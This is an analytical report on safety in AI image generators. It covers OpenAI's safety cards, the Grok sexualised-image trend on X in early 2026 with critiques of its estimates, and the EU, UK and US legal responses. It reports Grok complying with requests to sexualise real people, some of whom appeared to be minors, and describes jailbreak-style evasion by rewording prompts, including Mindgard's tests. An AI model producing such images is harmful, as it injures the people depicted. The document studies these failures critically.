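In its April card for Images 2.0, OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful cyber risk, reasoning that image models can't create and run code. That argument was weak, because a picture can contain code that a person or another program can copy out and run. In September, OpenAI tested cyber capability directly instead, and used the argument only for AI self-improvement.

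### Fixed prompts and real users

OpenAI tested the product with its real safeguards in place. In the April test, it also recorded what each filter did, which outside researchers such as Lee and colleagues couldn't see.

The prompts are a fixed set, however, and determined users adapt. If a request fails, they can reword it, split it over several messages or simply repeat it. Suppose a prompt had a constant 1% chance of producing an unsafe picture that escapes the filters. Fifty attempts would then succeed at least once with a probability of

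$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Account suspensions should stop some people before they get that far. But rewording a prompt can also work. In the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, security researchers report that a problematic prompt still produced disturbing pictures after small changes.

The rates greatly overstate how often ordinary users get unsafe pictures, because these users rarely ask for anything harmful. OpenAI produces more than 4 billion images a week, according to the figure Arab48 cites. Applying the 1.72% rate to all of them would treat every user as an attacker, so the result, nearly 70 million unsafe pictures, is meaningless. Still, even a rate of one in a million would mean about 4,000 unsafe pictures a week. To estimate the real number, OpenAI would have to grade a very large random sample of ordinary pictures, because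 unsafe ones are so rare.

The definition of harm matters at least as much as the choice of prompts. *FVH-Bench*, which defines harm more broadly, scored nearly 95% of the assessed pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 above 4 for harm. OpenAI found that about 1% to 2% of its own prompts led to an unsafe picture. A developer's low rate therefore guarantees little under someone else's standard, though the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's grader is wrong, since the prompts, policies and scoring were all different.

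The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also don't report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A service that blocked every request would get a perfect score in OpenAI's last column, because it would produce no unsafe pictures. OpenAI did measure how often harmless requests were blocked for video, in its test of Sora 2's filters. The same test for pictures would show whether the safeguards around Images 2.5 became more accurate or only more restrictive.

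### Google, xAI and other developers

Google DeepMind's cards for its video models Gemini Omni Flash and Veo 3.1 Lite give no safety figures comparable to OpenAI's. Readers can't use the cards to calculate how much harmful output a model produces or how much the filters catch.

Alibaba's *InGuard* provides more numbers than OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, including how much different safeguards interfere with harmless requests, which the cards don't report. Its results come from a controlled experiment on a safeguard, while OpenAI's concern a service that people use. Downloads of Qwen-Image don't automatically include InGuard.

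Independent tests can partly make up for uneven disclosure. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applies one protocol to seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro from Google and Seedream 4.5 from ByteDance. The protocol combines standard test sets with adversarial attacks, requests in several languages and checks for compliance with rules. The report finds that safety varies sharply between models. It does not cover xAI's image generator, because the xAI model it tests, Grok 4.1 Fast, is a language model.

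Tests like these can't replace the developers' own records, because outsiders can see only whether the system returns a picture. Rates would be comparable across companies if Google, xAI and ByteDance ran a shared set of prompts and counted safe, blocked and unsafe results as OpenAI does, and if one independent grader scored the results for all of them. If each company also broke down its results by filter, as OpenAI did in April, readers could see how much of each service's safety comes from its backbone.

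## What was observed in public services, and how the law responded

Outsiders can rarely count the harmful pictures an image service makes, because the service delivers them privately. But Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted pictures as public replies on Musk's social network, X, where researchers could collect them in bulk. By one estimate, it posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The EU's investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the UK's had produced no provisional finding by mid-October.

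### The Grok trend and X's response

xAI had presented Grok as more permissive than its competitors. In the summer of 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode", which allowed partial adult nudity and sexually suggestive content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok sexual images draw rebuke, France flags content as illegal*. The company's rules still prohibited pornography that used a real person's likeness and all sexual content involving minors.

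In late December, many users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone else's post and ask it to edit the photograph there. Gold reports for CNN, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, that the first requests were often for bikinis. Copyleaks, which detects AI content, found that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves for marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. Some of the resulting pictures showed people who looked like minors.

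Musk helped spread the trend. He reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, argues that Musk's posts drew a lot of extra attention to the images Grok would generate. Use of the image tool surged on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any posted image with one click.

On 1 January, a user complained that the feature didn't properly exclude children, and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails. The next day, Grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* treats this post as an admission, but the chatbot wrote it in answer to users' questions, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew.

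Musk said on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X's safety account added that the company removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible. Musk and X both treated the problem as one of users' conduct. When CNN asked xAI for comment, it replied only with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

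X then limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X eventually imposed a worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated pictures of that kind only where they are illegal. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis on X, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website.

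### The estimate of 3 million images

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group's researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and photorealistic. The researchers then scaled this share up to the whole collection:

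$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.00 \text{ million}$$

The published estimate of 3,002,712 images implies a total of 4.62 million, which the study rounds to 4.6 million. Over eleven days, or 15,840 minutes, the estimate averages 189.6 images a minute, so the stated rate of 190 is correct.

Random sampling adds little uncertainty. With 20,000 images, the 95% range is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. Mistakes by the classifier could matter ten times as much. The study reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the classifier's precision $P$ and recall $R$:

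$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The true number is the estimate multiplied by $P/R$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If the two are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate is correct. But an F1 of 95% is also compatible with perfect recall and a precision of 90.5%, or the reverse, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million.

The definition affects the meaning of the number more than either kind of error. The researchers counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or in a sexual pose or situation. If a woman asked Grok for a picture of herself in a bikini, that picture would count. The researchers didn't examine prompts or original photographs, so the study can't show how many pictures were edits, how many people had consented, or how many originals were already sexualised. It establishes that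 Grok produced sexualised pictures on an enormous scale, but not how many were non-consensual intimate imagery.

The figure for children is based on far fewer images. An AI-assisted process, with manual review, found 101 sexualised images of people clearly under 18 in the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the whole collection, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the result, because 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and the study's definition includes swimwear, while legal definitions of abuse material vary. Even 19,000 would be a very large number of sexualised images of children for a mainstream service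 to publish.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's average works out at almost 11,400 sexualised images an hour. Bloomberg reported a lower rate from a different analysis, up to 6,700 an hour over one day in late December. Both figures could be right because they cover different dates and the trend was still growing in December.

### What AI Forensics found in the requests

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) studied both requests and images, collecting 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images it had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud did the work for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. The study's summary page, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), reports that 53% of the images contained people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81% of those people appeared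 to be women.

CNN gives the 53% as a share of the images of people, but AI Forensics gives it as a share of all the images. The difference could be large. If only 80% of the images showed people, 53% of all images would be about 66% of the images of people.

Google's Gemini model classified about 400 of the images (2%) as showing someone aged 18 or younger. This figure isn't comparable with the other study's 0.5% for sexualised images of children, because it includes 18-year-olds and people in any kind of clothing. Estimating age from a face is also difficult, especially near 18. More troublingly, the organisation also found that some users asked for minors in erotic positions and that Grok complied.

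Terms such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were common in the requests, which suggests that many users were asking for changes to photographs of other people. This wording makes it hard to argue that most of the pictures were self-promotion, though it doesn't prove a lack of consent in any single case. AI Forensics' follow-up *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that 83% of requesters appeared male and that simple, direct requests were enough.

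*Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found a similar pattern. Of 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised. The analysis covered only abusive requests, so it shows who was targeted but not how common abuse was among Grok's users.

None of these percentages is an attack success rate. If sexual requests were common enough, a service that refused 90% of them could still have a feed in which half the pictures were sexual.

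### How much came from the model and how much from the product

The trend depended on two abilities of Grok's models. The backbone had to interpret a short request in a thread, including whom "her" referred to. Aurora, the generator that xAI paired with Grok, had to change the clothes in a photograph while keeping the person recognisable. An older generator with a small text encoder would have done both badly. In that respect, the case supports the worry that better comprehension makes harm easier.

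*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied when users asked to see the people in photographs in revealing clothes. The system could already decline some requests. The problem was largely where xAI had set the limit, because users could ask for a stranger in a bikini without having to bypass a safeguard.

The closest thing to an experiment happened in January. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. If the number of other pictures had stayed the same, the number of revealing ones would have fallen by about 90%. Yet AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could still generate far more explicit images on Grok's website and app than on X. If the website and app used the same generator as X, as seems likely, the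 company had changed the rules around the model but not what the model could draw.

The fall can't be credited to technical safeguards alone. The limit to paying users began a few days earlier, and participants may have lost interest or become nervous about the publicity. Verified users accounted for 22% of generations before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics criticises X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. But charging for the tool probably did reduce the harm somewhat, because it removes many casual users and links requests to a payment.

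X's design also determined how far the pictures spread. Someone who makes such a picture in a private chatbot has to save it and post it somewhere. On X, the stranger's photograph was already there, the request took one click or one short reply, and Grok published the result in the same thread. The person depicted, their followers and other users could all see it there, and other users could copy the idea. I think this explains most of the scale, although nobody has measured how many people would have made the same pictures in private.

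Internal decisions also seem to have mattered, but the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok and had complained about restrictions on its image and video generator at a meeting shortly before the trend. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced that they were leaving, without giving reasons. Vergnolle cites reports, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025.

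Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that developers can build safeguards that check whether a picture contains a child and make the system more cautious if it does. He added that such checks slow the service, use more computation and sometimes block harmless requests. OpenAI's checks on uploaded pictures and finished images have the same drawbacks, which xAI could also have accepted.

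Some of the harm may stem from the training data. Plaintiffs have accused xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, but the accusation remains unproven. The concern is reasonable, because in 2023 researchers found at least 1,008 instances of such material in a large public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. But training data free of this material wouldn't have prevented most of the bikini edits, since ordinary photographs include plenty of swimwear.

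The causes multiply each other's effects, so it isn't possible to assign, say, 30% of the harm to the model and 70% to the product. If easy editing led to ten times as many requests, and a permissive policy led Grok to fulfil five times as large a share of them, together they would multiply the number of pictures by 50. Removing easy editing alone would then prevent 90% of the pictures, and removing the permissive policy alone would prevent 80%. Either change would have prevented most of the harm, and xAI and X could have made both without retraining the model.

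### Images that nobody requested

In 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported that ChatGPT produced gory and sexualised images in response to a request that specified no such content. OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but the researchers said variations still worked. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Mindgard got similar results from Grok, but that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it.

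Like Ekō's tests of Sora 2, these cases show that a service can produce such pictures, but not how often it does. Ten disturbing pictures could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. Mindgard says repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which would explain why a journalist saw only refusals, but it does not give a success rate.

### The wider problem of abusive imagery

Grok is only one source of sexual images of children. Free Malaysia Today notes that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that identifies child sexual abuse material online, reported a 400% increase in AI-generated abuse imagery in the first six months of 2025, before the Grok trend. The figure covers what the foundation's analysts identified, so it partly depends on what people report and where analysts look. It also does not include which generators people used. Better searching alone is still unlikely to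 explain an increase this large.

Nudification tools, which are apps and websites made to undress people in photographs, are another source. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide by a law firm that represents victims, reports that people had downloaded such apps 483 million times by April 2026. One person can install several apps, so downloads don't equal users, but the demand doesn't depend on Grok. The guide also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children who had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025.

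### The investigations in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle, who studied X's compliance, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok in its risk assessments, whether as part of its service or as a related system. If the Commission accepted a narrower reading of the Act, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

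The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under this law. It has fined X once, €120 million in December 2025, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. That was before the Commission said in January that it was looking into the Grok images. InSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that critics find the Commission too hesitant in general, and that the Commission answers that its decisions have to stand up in court.

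Ofcom, the UK media regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026. In an update that October, Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. The issues include how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. At the time of the update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional view or imposed a penalty.

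Ofcom says it can't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. It can investigate a picture that Grok posts on X, but may not be able to investigate the same picture in a private Grok conversation.

Ofcom obtained some changes anyway. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, and Ofcom calls the developer SpaceXAI. After talks with Ofcom, the developer blocked the standalone service from generating or showing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images there. X also fixed a fault that had let accounts without an age check access some pornography.

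These restrictions have not always worked. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters found Grok still sexualising people even when users had explicitly said that the subjects didn't consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still available on Grok's platform. That content may be older than the restrictions, so the Reuters test is better evidence that the safeguards failed.

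In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Canada's privacy regulator had already found in June that Grok broke privacy law by enabling non-consensual deepfakes, according to *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026).

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

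Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit and intimate content or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may place such systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them in the EU. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

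Because the ban applies to the tool, it can in principle prevent an abusive picture from being made, which the marking duties in the same Act cannot. How the ban applies is fairly clear for a website that only undresses people in pictures. It is less clear for a general image editor, because a fashion shop and a harasser can both use its ability to change clothes. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Developers of general tools will probably use the guidelines to judge how strong their safeguards have to be.

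On the first day, the Commission also sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. This could be effective because a few companies control most of the ways people find apps, while the people who run the tools can move to another country or change their name.

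Early compliance was poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. Together, the sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Only one site, subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Most of the operators therefore didn't stop voluntarily, though a first-day check can't show whether enforcement will work. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best way forward when the EU could enforce its existing rules more vigorously.

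### Removal duties and lawsuits in the United States

The main federal law is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and took full effect on 19 May 2026, four months after the Grok trend. The act makes it a crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must give people a way to report such images and must remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). People can complain to the agency if a platform misses the deadline. In May, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

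A removal duty can limit how long a picture spreads, but it applies only after someone has made and posted the picture. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* argues that reporting systems put the burden on victims, and that bikini pictures probably would not qualify for removal. Legal 500's guide takes a broader view and counts pictures of a person in only underwear as intimate. If the narrower view is right, much of what Grok produced in January would fall outside the law.

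Minnesota went further and banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images. The ban began on 1 August 2026 and carries fines of $500,000. xAI asked a court to block the law and failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Masnick has no sympathy for such apps but considers the law badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He also thinks it lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech.

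In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon each sued SpaceX over Grok. *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* (Tom's Guide, citing Reuters) calls these the first lawsuits by US states over the controversy. Both states rely on consumer protection law, arguing that the companies misled people about what Grok would block. Virginia also alleges that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, or about 30 pictures, were still publicly accessible on X at least a week after they were identified.

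These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that Virginia wants the companies to give up any gains from the practices and pay a penalty for each wilful violation. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it tightened its protections promptly when it learned of the misuse, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. In a separate case brought by the British politician Jess Asato, it denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated material can't breach a person's right to privacy.

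Much of the US litigation is about who is responsible for a picture that a user requests and a company's model produces. The US Justice Department argued in August that only the users are to blame, according to The New Republic. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, and xAI has sued a user. Section 230, which shields US platforms from liability for what their users post, may protect xAI less than usual. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told CNN that it has never prevented prosecution for federal crimes, including those involving child sexual abuse material. The pictures in this case also came from xAI's own generator, rather than being uploaded by users.
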